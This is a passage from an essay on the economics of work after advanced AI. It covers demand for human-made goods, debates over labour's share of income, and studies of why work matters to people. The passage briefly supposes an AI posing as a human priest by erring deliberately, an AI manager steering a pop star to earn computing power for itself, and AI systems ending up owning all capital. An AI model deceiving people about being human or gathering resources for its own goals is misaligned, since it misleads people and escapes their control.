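Ruth valued the recipe most when her own effort had produced it. Buyers can have a similar preference about other people's effort. A woman might enjoy a loaf equally whether a person or a machine baked it, but get nothing from a machine-written eulogy for her brother, even if his oldest friend would have written the same words. Her preference doesn't depend on whether the friend would have enjoyed writing it.

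Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes a culmination outcome, the result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about. Sen argued that people can care about the process behind a choice, including who makes it. The distinction also applies to production. The two eulogies are the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

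Economists can include who made a good in a utility function, so wanting a human author is not irrational. But they usually can't represent this preference as a fixed bonus for human work. A fixed bonus would describe someone who would pay $5 extra for each of a human cook, plumber and lift operator. For most people, the bonus probably ranges from nothing for a plumber to nearly the whole value of a eulogy.

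### Nostalgic jobs

Korinek and Juelfs call jobs "nostalgic" when people get them only because they are human, though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. Such jobs survive only if buyers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do the work at least as well, and have enough income to pay for human work.

Each condition could fail. A robot priest that understands the human psyche better than any person might pass as human, perhaps by making small mistakes on purpose. AI judges might be more accurate and more humane than human ones, in which case insisting on a human judge would mean accepting more bias in sentencing. And a town that wants to hire human tutors can't if its residents have neither wages nor capital.

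*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) distinguishes reasons for hiring people that will probably fade from reasons that might last. For example, a patient who chooses a human doctor because she expects fewer mistakes has a reason to switch once machines make fewer mistakes than doctors. In the meantime, Korinek expects many professionals to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice to clients who trust people more than machines.

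The more durable reasons for preferring a human provider depend on the provider being human. Clients may want a therapist who has actually suffered, and parents may want a carer who is really fond of their child. Football and ballet audiences want to watch other people reach the limits of what a human body can do. Some religions hold that only people have souls, and so require that a person perform certain acts.

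Korinek expects even this demand to shrink, because choosing a person will mean giving up more and more quality as machines improve. That is plausible for therapy, where the client also wants to get better. It is less convincing for sport, since people still watch the 100 metres even though cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century.

### What people say and what they pay

Researchers often test for a human premium by showing people the same work under different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews these studies. When a painting is labelled as AI-made, people like it less and rate it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. In one study, ratings fell even though participants said they couldn't tell the works apart. Researchers have found similar effects for music, for abstract paintings at an art fair, and for the credibility of news headlines.

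Lower trust in AI-written headlines may not show that readers value a journalist's involvement, since they may be guessing that the headlines are less accurate. Participants in label studies are also told who made the work, whereas people outside the laboratory often have to guess. According to the subtitle of *Beauty Is Human*, people who love AI-generated art think a human made it. If so, AI-generated art receives some of the human premium.

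Surveys find widespread support for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, although saying so does not commit anyone to paying more.

*Creative destruction* (2026) reports an experiment with real choices, in which games designed by people competed with games designed by AI. Consumers who didn't know who had made each game were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI games, and those who did know were willing to pay 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance (p = 0.79), and the paper concludes that it found no evidence of an intrinsic preference for human-made products. Consumers showed no such preference even though they knew how much effort had gone into the games, which usually makes people value human work more.

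The p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 cents on that difference, so the experiment could have missed a human premium of several cents. Still, any such premium was too small to make up for whatever consumers preferred about the AI games.

Imas describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel in which participants bid for physical art prints, some made by people and some by AI. Participants valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For AI-made prints, the increase was 21 per cent. Imas attributes the difference to AI work seeming reproducible however few copies exist. His essay gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are.

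Stated preferences for human work therefore seem more likely to persist for some goods than for others when people have to pay. Unlike a unique print, a cheap game is close to a commodity. Neither experiment tested counselling sessions or concert tickets, for which the case for a human premium is stronger.

### When the demand supports wages

Even a strong preference for human work may not keep many people employed if machine-made goods are very cheap. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between two goods when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the price of human-made goods relative to machine-made goods reduces the ratio of human-made to machine-made goods that people buy by about 2 per cent.

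Suppose buyers start by spending equal amounts on each, and human-made goods then become *r* times dearer relative to machine-made goods. If σ is constant,

spending on human-made goods ÷ spending on machine-made goods = r^(1 − σ)

For example, suppose concerts by people and by robots both cost $50, and the price of a robot concert then falls to 50 cents. Human concerts are now 100 times dearer in relative terms, though their price in dollars hasn't changed. With σ = 0.5, the ratio is 100^0.5, or 10, so human concerts get 10/11 of the spending. With σ = 2, the ratio is 1/100. Someone with $100 to spend on concerts used to buy one of each, and would now buy the following:

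| Elasticity of substitution | Share spent on human concerts | Human concerts | Robot concerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 198 |

In the first row, cheap robot music frees up money for human musicians. In the last row, human musicians lose 98 per cent of their bookings unless they cut their prices. Buyers in both rows like human concerts enough to spend as much on them as on robot concerts at the start, so we can't learn which row people are in by asking whether they value human work.

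Wages also depend on how many people want these jobs. Suppose a town always spends $20,000 a day on human-provided services. If 100 people provide them, each earns $200 a day. If 900 others lose their jobs to machines and move into the same work, each of the 1,000 workers earns $20. This is why Korinek and Juelfs warn that wages could fall below subsistence even though some nostalgic jobs survive. They think wages could stay above that level if there are enough such jobs.

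Buyers may also want the work of particular people. Football fans pay more to see Lionel Messi play than they would to see just anyone. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* is an informal essay about "transformative AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at all work. It predicts that human therapists will become a luxury good, with steady demand only for the best, and offers a guess that AI could handle 80 to 90 per cent of requests for therapy. A society could therefore spend heavily on human work and still have little paid work for most people.

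### Human involvement as the scarce good

Imas argues that AI will shift spending towards human work by making people richer, whereas the concert example assumes that people divide their spending the same way however rich they are. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap, and Americans spent the extra income on other things. He cites an estimate that more than three quarters of such shifts between industries come from people wanting different things as they get richer, and about a quarter from changes in relative prices.

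If AI makes commodities cheap, Imas expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person doing the work is part of the product. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts, which together with similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

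He also thinks people won't get their fill of these goods, because part of what they want is to have something others can't, and that desire has no natural limit. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. But things that require no new human work, such as a private beach or the *Mona Lisa*, can also satisfy a wish to exclude others, and even the AI-made prints gained value from being unique.

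Starbucks is Imas's main example of a company that learned this lesson. It automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. The example is suggestive, but Starbucks was comparing baristas with the machines it had, so we don't know what its customers would choose if a robot were equally good company.

Imas accepts that labour's share of national income may fall, but he thinks it won't fall to zero, because demand for relational goods will keep growing. He also says the argument works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that make commodities for export could lose that business without having enough rich customers at home.

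### Trammell and Patel against Thompson

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect a much smaller role for human work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they argue that after full automation the owners of capital will eventually receive almost all income, and that inequality will keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily. They compare capital today to water in a desert. If all the oasis owners dig more wells, the price of water falls so far that their total income drops. Capital has behaved similarly because it needs workers, but once robots can do the work, adding more robots will stay useful.

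They deal with concerts and football in a footnote. Their definition of full automation allows humans to keep doing some jobs, as long as the machine-made alternative is close enough that people don't rapidly shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful. This amounts to assuming that σ isn't much below 1, so the dispute is largely about which row of the table describes people's preferences.

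Ben Thompson, who writes about technology and business, replies in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He doubts that inequality would matter much if robots could meet everyone's material needs. He also finds it odd to suppose that AI could become that capable and still obey people and the property laws of 2025. Like Tabarrok, he expects people to keep finding new kinds of work as machines take over the old ones.

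His main argument is that people want other people. He says listeners enjoy his podcast partly because a real person is making the mistakes. He argues that people will overwhelmingly prefer human lovers to robots, and that flawless robot-made gifts won't impress those lovers. He expects AI art to make human art more valuable. He also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency, because they assume people will still envy one another in a world of plenty but overlook the possibility that people will still want one another's work.

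Thompson is probably right about the preference, but it may not create many jobs, even if people value human company as much as ever. A podcast can reach millions of listeners, so a few hosts can satisfy a lot of demand. And most people who want a human partner or friend don't want to hire one.

Trammell returned to the question in March 2026, in the Forethought essay discussed earlier. He shows that labour's share of income can rise towards 100 per cent even though human work adds little to people's well-being in his model. This is because prices reflect what one more unit is worth, and an extra unit of machine-made goods is worth almost nothing once people have plenty of them. Under his utility function, with one unit of human labour, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when there is one unit of the machine-made good, 52 per cent when there are five and 99 per cent when there are ten.

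This also answers Patel's remark that he doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold up the building of a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star). They wouldn't have to, because robots could build robots without any human help while people still spent most of their money on concerts.

Trammell nevertheless thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero. His utility function is additively separable, so machine-made goods never make a concert less enjoyable, but in reality the two compete for people's time. Suppose someone values an evening with a human band at 1 unit and an evening of machine-made entertainment at 3. She still likes human music, but she would spend every evening on the machine-made entertainment even if the band were free, much as most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse if horses cost nothing.

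Trammell also argues that inventors keep creating new goods. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, although the company controlled its supply and many people loved the drink. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts and spend everything else on songs, but people invented cars and smartphones. In a reply to Imas, Trammell observes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people still spend almost nothing on performers now that they are hundreds of times richer. He thinks Imas is wrong to use today's billionaires as a guide to what everyone will buy in a richer future with different goods.

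The historical record is weaker evidence than Trammell suggests, because nearly all the new entertainment had people in it. Someone who goes to the cinema instead of the theatre is still watching actors. Recordings have replaced live performers, but we haven't seen what happens when the rival product contains no people. Trammell concedes that people spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers, and that even enormous spending might not produce anything they prefer to Messi.

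In *Dos Capital* (January 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, criticises the whole debate. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but finds it absurd to assume, as they do, that people will keep control of far more capable AI systems, own most of the capital, and have their property rights respected indefinitely. If AI systems can own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it.

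*Dos Capital* quotes Thompson in support of this point but doesn't answer his claim that humans want humans. Mowshowitz comes closest when he complains that economists who assume human labour stays uniquely valuable have assumed their conclusion. That is fair when they offer no evidence, but researchers can study how readily people would replace a human singer or nurse. His stronger objection is that a preference for human singers creates jobs for singers only if the people who have it can pay. If AI systems that don't care for human music own everything, musicians have no paying audience, however reluctant people are to replace them.

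### The worker as part of the product

A robot can take over a bakery's ovens without changing the bread, but replacing the dancers in a human dance company would change what the audience came to see. For goods like the dance performance, human labour survives because it is part of the outcome people value, so the benefit can't be fully separated from the worker.

An AI system could direct the work even when a person performs it. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* suggests that a pop star might release largely AI-written music under her own name. An AI manager could also choose her songs, clothes and tour dates to earn money for more computing power. Her fans would still be watching a person, but her work would serve the AI system's goals.

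Some buyers also want the person's own judgement. A man who discovered that his counsellor had been repeating replies an AI system gave her through an earpiece could reasonably feel cheated. She attended every session, and the advice may have been excellent, but he was paying for someone to listen to him and decide what to say. Sen's point about the identity of the chooser applies here, because the counsellor can provide what he wants only if her own judgement directs some of the work.

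Workers whose products are valued because a person made them keep some bargaining power. If musicians go on strike, nobody can replace them with robots and still offer a human concert. But the strike puts pressure only on people who wanted to hear them, who may not be the people or AI systems that run the economy.

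## Work as part of what people value in their own lives

Most of what people would miss about work falls under four goods: income, activity and company, achievement, and being needed. For example, a musician who plays for people who want to hear a human band earns wages, gets to play, spends the evening with friends, and has several hundred people counting on her to turn up. AI could take some of these things away from her and leave the others.

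### Four goods

Of the things work provides, income is the easiest to replace, at least in principle. Dividends or a payment from the state can buy the same food as a wage. Economists' usual utility function already includes consumption, so it can account for the loss of wages, which is a problem of distribution.

That function does not include activity or company. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues) describes Marie Jahoda's theory that a job supplies a structure for the day, social contact, a shared purpose, an identity and regular activity as well as pay. Jahoda helped study Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its factory in the depression of the 1930s. One woman there said that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money.

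An economist can add a term for activity and company, as for Clara, the baker who enjoys trial baking whatever comes of it. A choir, a class or a football club could supply much of this. A job has the advantage of paying people to turn up even on days when they don't feel like it, and some people would organise their time badly without that. But a week can be busy and sociable even if the work isn't necessary.

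Achievement is different because its value depends on how effort and result combine. Reaching the end of a marathon means a lot to someone who trained for it and ran it, but very little if she took a taxi there. Effort and result interact in the same way in Ruth's wish to find the rye recipe herself. AI doesn't take marathons away, because a runner can choose a goal that she can only reach by running. The goals AI can take away are those that require being first, as Ruth's does.

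### Being needed

Suppose a village doctor treats 20 patients a day. If she stayed at home, a doctor in the next village could see 5 of them, and the other 15 would go without. We can measure how much the village needs her as

patients treated if she works − patients treated if she doesn't

which is 20 − 5, or 15. Then an AI clinic opens that could treat all 20 just as well. She can carry on as before, with the same skill and the same grateful patients, but the difference is now 20 − 20, or zero.

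An economist could add "being needed" to a village doctor's utility function as another good. But how much of it she has depends on both her own work and what her patients would get without her, so the definition of the good still contains the interaction between the two. Her effort is worth most to her when other people have no alternative, which makes the good awkward to replace. If the village closed its AI clinic on Tuesdays, 15 patients would depend on her again, but only because the village had put them at risk for her benefit.

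People would still need each other in some ways. A choir with only one bass would need him to sing, and a girl would want her own father at the school play. These needs would last because people want a particular person, or because the activity only counts if people do it themselves, much as some buyers want work done by humans. The needs are real, and they don't depend on anyone falling ill. But a doctor who had treated patients for thirty years might not find singing in a choir an adequate substitute.

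### A job or the same money

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh that separated the effects of income from the other effects of having a job. Bangladeshi law bars these refugees from formal employment, and 11 per cent of the sample reported working in the previous month.

The researchers randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey. Those in the cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey. The third group earned about 450 taka a week by working, on average for three days a week and two and a half hours a day. They went round their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing. The researchers explained that aid organisations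 would use the information to plan services.

Work raised an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which would be hard to fake to please an interviewer. At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers an extra week of work. About 70 per cent were willing to do it for nothing, and 55 per cent preferred unpaid work to receiving 200 taka for a brief survey, about as much as the average refugee had in savings.

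The reasons for the gain are less certain. Workers had only slightly more conversations than people in the cash group, and the extra ones were on days off. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference. The clearest sign came from asking people to rank themselves against the person who brings the most value to their family. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than cash recipients did. Men's rankings rose when they worked and fell when they only received cash, while women's rose in both groups.

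This looks like a desire to be needed, but the families in the cash group got just as much money. The men seem to have valued having earned it. That could be an interaction between effort and income, or work may have been worth something to them whether or not it paid. Telling these apart would require a fourth group that worked for eight weeks without pay, as in Ruth's table of four situations. The unpaid extra week suggests that work had some value in itself, though people who have just earned two months' wages may feel differently about working a week unpaid than people who have earned nothing.

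The experiment has an unusual strength as evidence about a world without work because hardly anyone in the camps had a job, so the refugees were not comparing themselves with neighbours who worked. But they were also poor, confined and recently driven from their homes. By the researchers' screening test, 78 per cent were depressed, and the men came from a community that expected them to provide for their families. People with money, freedom to travel and many clubs to join might get much less from a job counting their neighbours.

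### How few hours are enough

A small amount of work seems to bring most of the psychological benefit. Kamerāde and colleagues used survey data on nearly 85,000 people of working age in the UK between 2009 and 2018. They compared people with themselves at different times, so that lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people wouldn't affect the result. Mental health was scored from 0 to 36, and the gains in points from starting work were:

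| Position before working | Up to 8 hours a week | 36 to 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| Unemployed women | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Men neither working nor seeking work | 0.38 (could be chance) | 0.64 (borderline) |
| Women neither working nor seeking work | 0.83 | 0.73 |

By these estimates, the first eight hours of work give unemployed men about 62 per cent of the mental health gain from a full-time job, and unemployed women about 80 per cent. Among people who already had jobs, mental health varied little with the number of hours. A job of up to eight hours raised life satisfaction by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale for unemployed men but made no clear difference for women.

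Working forty hours a week doesn't help people much more than working eight, so the benefit probably doesn't grow with each hour of activity and company. People may get enough company in one day, or the benefit may come from having a job at all. Kamerāde and colleagues suggest sharing out work if it becomes scarce, instead of leaving some people with none. One forty-hour job could become five eight-hour jobs. That would help during a long transition, but it leaves open what happens when AI does all the necessary work and the shared jobs exist only to give people something to do.

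The comparison is also between working and not working in a country where most adults of that age work. An unemployed person in Britain may have to spend up to 36 hours a week looking for a job, explain herself at parties, and worry about how long it will last. Some of the benefit of the first eight hours could be relief from all this. If nobody had a job, there would be no such relief to gain, and perhaps less harm to begin with. The survey can't separate the good that work does from the harm of being without it among people who have it. (People may also take a small job because they have started to feel better, though the researchers checked for this and found little sign of it.)

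### Work that comes to nothing

Whether invented jobs would help depends partly on how much people mind pointless work. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, paid 104 students at MIT to find pairs of the letter *s* on sheets of random letters. The first sheet paid 55 cents, and each further sheet paid 5 cents less. Some students wrote their names on their sheets and handed them to an experimenter, who looked them over and filed them. These students completed 9.03 sheets on average, and almost half carried on until the pay reached zero. Students completed an average of 6.77 sheets when the experimenter put their sheets on a pile without looking, and 6.34 when the experimenter shredded the sheets.

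In the other experiment, 40 male students at Harvard built identical Lego figures, earning $2.00 for the first and less for each one after it. For half of them, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the rest, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed him the same pieces again. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second group 7.2.

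This difference alone doesn't prove an interaction. The median student stopped at $1.01 in the first group and at $1.40 in the second, which an additive function can explain by valuing an intact figure at an extra 39 cents. The students' speed is better evidence. If meaning added a fixed amount to the value of each figure, faster builders should respond to pay in the same way in both groups. But speed and output were strongly correlated when the figures stayed intact (0.84) and only weakly correlated when they didn't (0.25). Ariely and colleagues conclude that meaning may affect the cost of effort non-additively. That is probably right, but each group had only 20 students, and the correlations could differ for other reasons, for example if boredom made the second group's behaviour more erratic.

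The results show that people care whether their work comes to anything, even at a tedious task that lasts an hour or so, but that very little is enough to satisfy them. Students whose sheets were glanced at and filed in a folder produced a third more than those whose sheets were put on a pile, though they could hardly have believed that anyone needed those letters found. Recognition of this kind would be easy to supply in a post-AGI economy, without AI's help and even if nobody needed the work. The experiments didn't test redundancy, though. The doctor's work isn't destroyed like the shredded sheets, since her patients still get well. But they would get well without her, and she has to live with that for years instead of an hour.

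### Working alongside AI

People who work with AI are already finding out what it is like to do less of a job. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of using ChatGPT. In the first, the AI did everything from the idea to the editing, and the student could only accept or reject what it produced. In the second, the student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing. In the third, the student worked with the AI at every stage.

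Students who could only approve or reject the AI's work were the least satisfied. They saved no time compared with the others, and readers rated their stories lower than those of students who worked with the AI throughout. Students who planned their stories were more satisfied, even though they left most of the writing to the AI. Deciding what to write seems to have mattered more to them than writing the sentences.

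The result may not hold as AI improves. Students who only approved the output also got worse stories, so they may have been unhappy with the story rather than with their part in it. ChatGPT 3.5 was an old model by 2026. With a much better model, a student's own outline might lower the story's quality, and she would then have to choose between a better story and one that was more her own.

Hosanagar and Ahn measured satisfaction rather than motivation. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, a study of employees, reports that working with AI has a moderate effect on motivation by changing how meaningful people find their work and how confident they are in their own creativity. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work with AI more meaningful when they took part in the decisions and remained accountable for the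 outcome. All of these people still helped produce the result, so the findings are a useful guide to designing jobs in the next few years but a much weaker guide to life after the jobs have gone.

### Lederman on the end of needed work

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman sets aside poverty and catastrophe and asks whether people's lives would be good if AI met all their important needs. Lederman, who is at the University of Texas at Austin, was brought up to admire discoverers, and he writes that he has had fits of dread about automation since ChatGPT's release.

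He first argues that the end of human discovery wouldn't be an irreparable loss. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he still saved all those people. The example is persuasive evidence that being first doesn't matter in itself, but it assumes that the aliens never shared their penicillin with us. Had they delivered it to every hospital in 1900, Fleming's work would have saved nobody, and we might well think that his life had lacked something. So the example also supports the value of being needed.

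Lederman accepts that being needed is valuable. He calls work that meets other people's significant needs and wants "service", and thinks it makes the worker's own life go better, so a world without needed work would lose something of value. But he disagrees with pessimists who think that nothing could make up for this loss. Much work is miserable, as the young Chinese workers who took up "lying flat" in 2021 pointed out, and love, friendship, new art and journeys to Mars could outweigh what people lost. He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it leaves you with no one to rescue.

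He thinks grief remains. In Val Camonica, the Italian valley his wife comes from, the dialects are dying out, with their separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts and their names for every hundred yards of the walk to the summer pastures. The old people mourn this, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Someone can reasonably grieve for something and still believe that losing it was for the best.

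Whether needed work affects the value of other goods is a separate question from whether other goods can compensate for its loss. A doctor might lose 5 points of utility because nobody needs her any more and gain 8 from better health and more time with her children. The hardline pessimist has to claim that no gain would be large enough. The young Karl Marx comes close to this in his notebooks of 1844, where people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need. On that view, needed work acts more like a multiplier on other goods than like a separate good, so a life without it stays incomplete however much we add. Lederman replies that this view mistakes the way he and Marx were brought up for a fundamental value, though his claim about Marx's psychology is a guess.

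He now understands enough of science and art to feel that he has a small part in them. He also worries that people would lose this feeling, even if they still had work to do, if AI's projects became as incomprehensible to them as ours are to cockroaches, a comparison he takes from Douglas Hofstadter.

### Hunters, games and chosen projects

Lederman quotes a more cheerful view from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggests that hunter-gatherers "might have imagined that life is meaningless without hunting". We don't hunt, and our lives don't seem meaningless to us. The comparison shows that people are bad at predicting what they could live without. But people who gave up hunting took up other work that somebody needed, such as farming, nursing and repairing roofs. History has no example of needed work disappearing with nothing to replace it, as it would in the post-AGI economy.

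The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia*, would welcome a post-AGI economy. "Work is bad for most people most of the time," he writes, and he wants people to hasten their own obsolescence at work. He thinks people could find purpose in games, which Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The definition covers chess, but also learning a piano piece or walking to the South Pole when you could fly. Lederman prefers to call these activities artificial projects.

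Artificial projects, such as games, are a good answer to the loss of achievement. Chess is more popular than ever, decades after a computer beat the world champion. But such projects don't suit everyone. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to an AI system and said that his world had collapsed. He could have kept playing other people, as most players do, but he couldn't have been the best player, human or AI.

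Games compensate less well for the loss of being needed. A goalkeeper's team needs her, but only because eleven people have agreed to play football. One of Lederman's readers objected that most people can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics, if anything, depend more on their jobs for meaning than other people do. Another reader, retired for four years, said they were perfectly happy with films, books and video games. That is encouraging, though someone born into a post-AGI economy couldn't look back on decades of being useful, as a retired person can.

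Nick Bostrom suggests in *Deep Utopia* that even raising children might not be safe from automation. As Lederman summarises it, if a robot would teach a child better and never lose its temper, a parent who insisted on doing the job would be selfish. This follows if care is only a means to a well-raised child, but Lederman doubts that it always is. When people help each other with small things, the value of helping may outweigh the benefit of having a robot do the task better. A child may also want her father in particular to read her a story, even if he reads badly, and a robot can't meet that need by reading well. Bostrom's argument is stronger for medicine than for bedtime stories, because hardly anyone would accept a worse surgeon for the sake of the surgeon's self-respect.

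### Cholbi's argument

People may want to be needed at work only because they have never had a real alternative. *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that policymakers should give the desire to work less weight than other desires, for roughly this reason. The idea of an adaptive preference comes from Jon Elster, who illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Giving up on the grapes is sensible, but the fox has no evidence about how they taste. Philosophers worry more about cases such as women who say they don't want higher education in a society that has always denied it to them.

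Adjusting to circumstances isn't suspicious in itself, so Michael Cholbi sets out three further criteria for treating a preference as suspect. First, people must have formed the preference under unjust conditions. Second, they must find the alternatives unthinkable because they see them as not for people like them. Third, their overall judgement must go beyond what their particular judgements support. Cholbi calls this underdetermination and treats it as a sign that the injustice produced the preference.

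He argues that the desire to work meets all these conditions. Nearly everyone has to work to live decently, often for poor pay and under surveillance they wouldn't accept from a government. Schools, welfare rules and politicians of every party treat a job as the mark of a responsible adult, so few people seriously consider doing without one. Workers complain about most aspects of their jobs but still approve of having a job. In a 2008 study he cites, 51 per cent of American workers were satisfied with their job as a whole, though for each of six aspects of the job, fewer than half were very satisfied.

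The evidence for underdetermination is weak. The six aspects were hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income, which leaves out companionship, achievement and being needed. A nurse could be lukewarm about all six and still have excellent reasons to value her job. The comparison is also between people who are "very satisfied" with a part and people who are merely satisfied with the whole. And if the goods of work interact, we shouldn't expect separate judgements of the parts to determine a judgement of the whole. Ruth could value her effort and the recipe together at more than the sum of the two without having been indoctrinated.

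Unthinkability doesn't fit everyone either. Cholbi notes that lottery winners and retired people often go on working though they hardly need the money, and many of them have tried not working. He could answer that people with money still live in a culture that admires work, and the refugee experiment gives some support for this. If cash made men feel less valuable to their families, the cause may well have been a social rule about what men should do rather than a need that only work can meet. But a theory is hard to test if it counts as evidence both people who have no alternative to work and people who turn one down. Better evidence would come from people who had lived comfortably without work for years, among others who did the same, and then had the chance to take a job.

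Cholbi's argument also applies to the desire not to work. Someone who has spent twenty years in a bad job may long never to work again, and that desire comes from unjust conditions too. She might have needed a good job rather than an end to work. In a post-AGI economy, needed work would be out of reach, and people who said they had never wanted it would sound rather like the fox who couldn't reach the grapes. Cholbi could discount their contentment only if their conditions were unjust, but even in just conditions they would have no better evidence than the fox about what they were missing.

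Cholbi questions whether people's current utility function is a reliable guide to what is good for them, rather than adding a good to that function or identifying an interaction in it. It is fair to question the belief that an adult without a job is worth less than one with a job, and a policymaker could reasonably give that belief little weight. The wish to be useful to other people is harder to dismiss. Parents and volunteers have it too, and nobody needs an employer to teach it to them.

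## How work shapes the values people hold

The desire to work might not last long once nobody has a job, whether or not it is a good guide to what benefits people. The formation claim is that people's values would stay the same. Most economic models can't test this claim because they take people's preferences as given and don't include how those preferences formed.

### Preferences as a starting point

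Many textbooks take their definition of economics from the *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932), which defines it as the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have alternative uses. Economics in this sense is neutral about the ends themselves. Robbins imagines a community of pleasure-seekers who become ascetics after a visit from a preacher like Savonarola. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, and these changes are all that concern the economist.

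An economist could treat a town that stopped caring about work in the same way. She could predict how the price of flour would change, but she couldn't explain why the town had changed or judge whether it had lost anything. Laera (2025) argues in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions* that this apparent neutrality conceals a normative stance. That seems right once economists measure welfare, because counting the town as better off whenever it gets more of what it now wants assumes that its present wants are the ones that matter.

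Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people, and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes. For example, people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker argue that listening builds skill, so each hour of music yields more appreciation. If a novice needs an hour to get the enjoyment that an experienced listener gets in fifteen minutes, and time counts as part of the price, then the novice pays more for the same enjoyment. Their underlying taste for music could be identical.

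A baker's views about crust might work like this too. After twenty years of baking she can tell breads apart, but her grandchildren, who have never baked, can't. They therefore get less enjoyment from good crust for the same money, and buy less of it. On this account the formation claim is true almost by definition, because only skills and costs change. But that won't reassure anyone who hoped people in the town would keep buying rye.

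Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and want economists to judge it by its usefulness. It seems more useful for explaining tastes in bread and music than for explaining a belief such as "adults ought to be useful to other people", because someone who drops that belief hasn't just become less skilled at enjoying usefulness.

### How a value passes to the next generation

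*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models preferences as something children acquire. For example, some people in a town might hold a work ethic, meaning they think everyone should do useful work, while the rest think work is optional. Each parent has one child. Parents with the work ethic pass it on directly with probability *d*₁, and the other parents pass on their view with probability *d*₂. A child who doesn't take up the parent's view copies an adult picked at random from the whole town.

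Let *q* be the share of people with the work ethic. In each generation, *q*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *q*) children of parents with the work ethic end up without it, and (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*₂)*q* children of the other parents acquire it. The difference between these flows is the change in *q*:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂)

The work ethic spreads if parents who hold it put more effort into passing it on than other parents put into passing on their own view. Change is fastest when a town is evenly split between the two views, because a child is then most likely to meet someone who disagrees with their parent. If both groups' efforts stay the same, the view with more effort behind it eventually replaces the other completely.

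Parents in the model choose their effort, though. Bisin and Verdier assume "imperfect empathy", which means that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values. A mother with the work ethic thinks her idle son is living badly even if he is perfectly happy. Let *V*₁ be how much worse she considers it for him to hold the other view, and *V*₂ the same for parents on the other side. With a simple cost of effort, in a version that Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, set out, the efforts are

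d₁ = (1 − q)V₁ and d₂ = qV₂

Parents in a minority try harder to pass on their view because their children are unlikely to pick it up from anyone else, while parents in a large majority can rely on neighbours to pass it on. So neither view disappears as long as *V*₁ and *V*₂ are both positive, and *q* settles at *V*₁ ÷ (*V*₁ + *V*₂).

### When automation weakens a value

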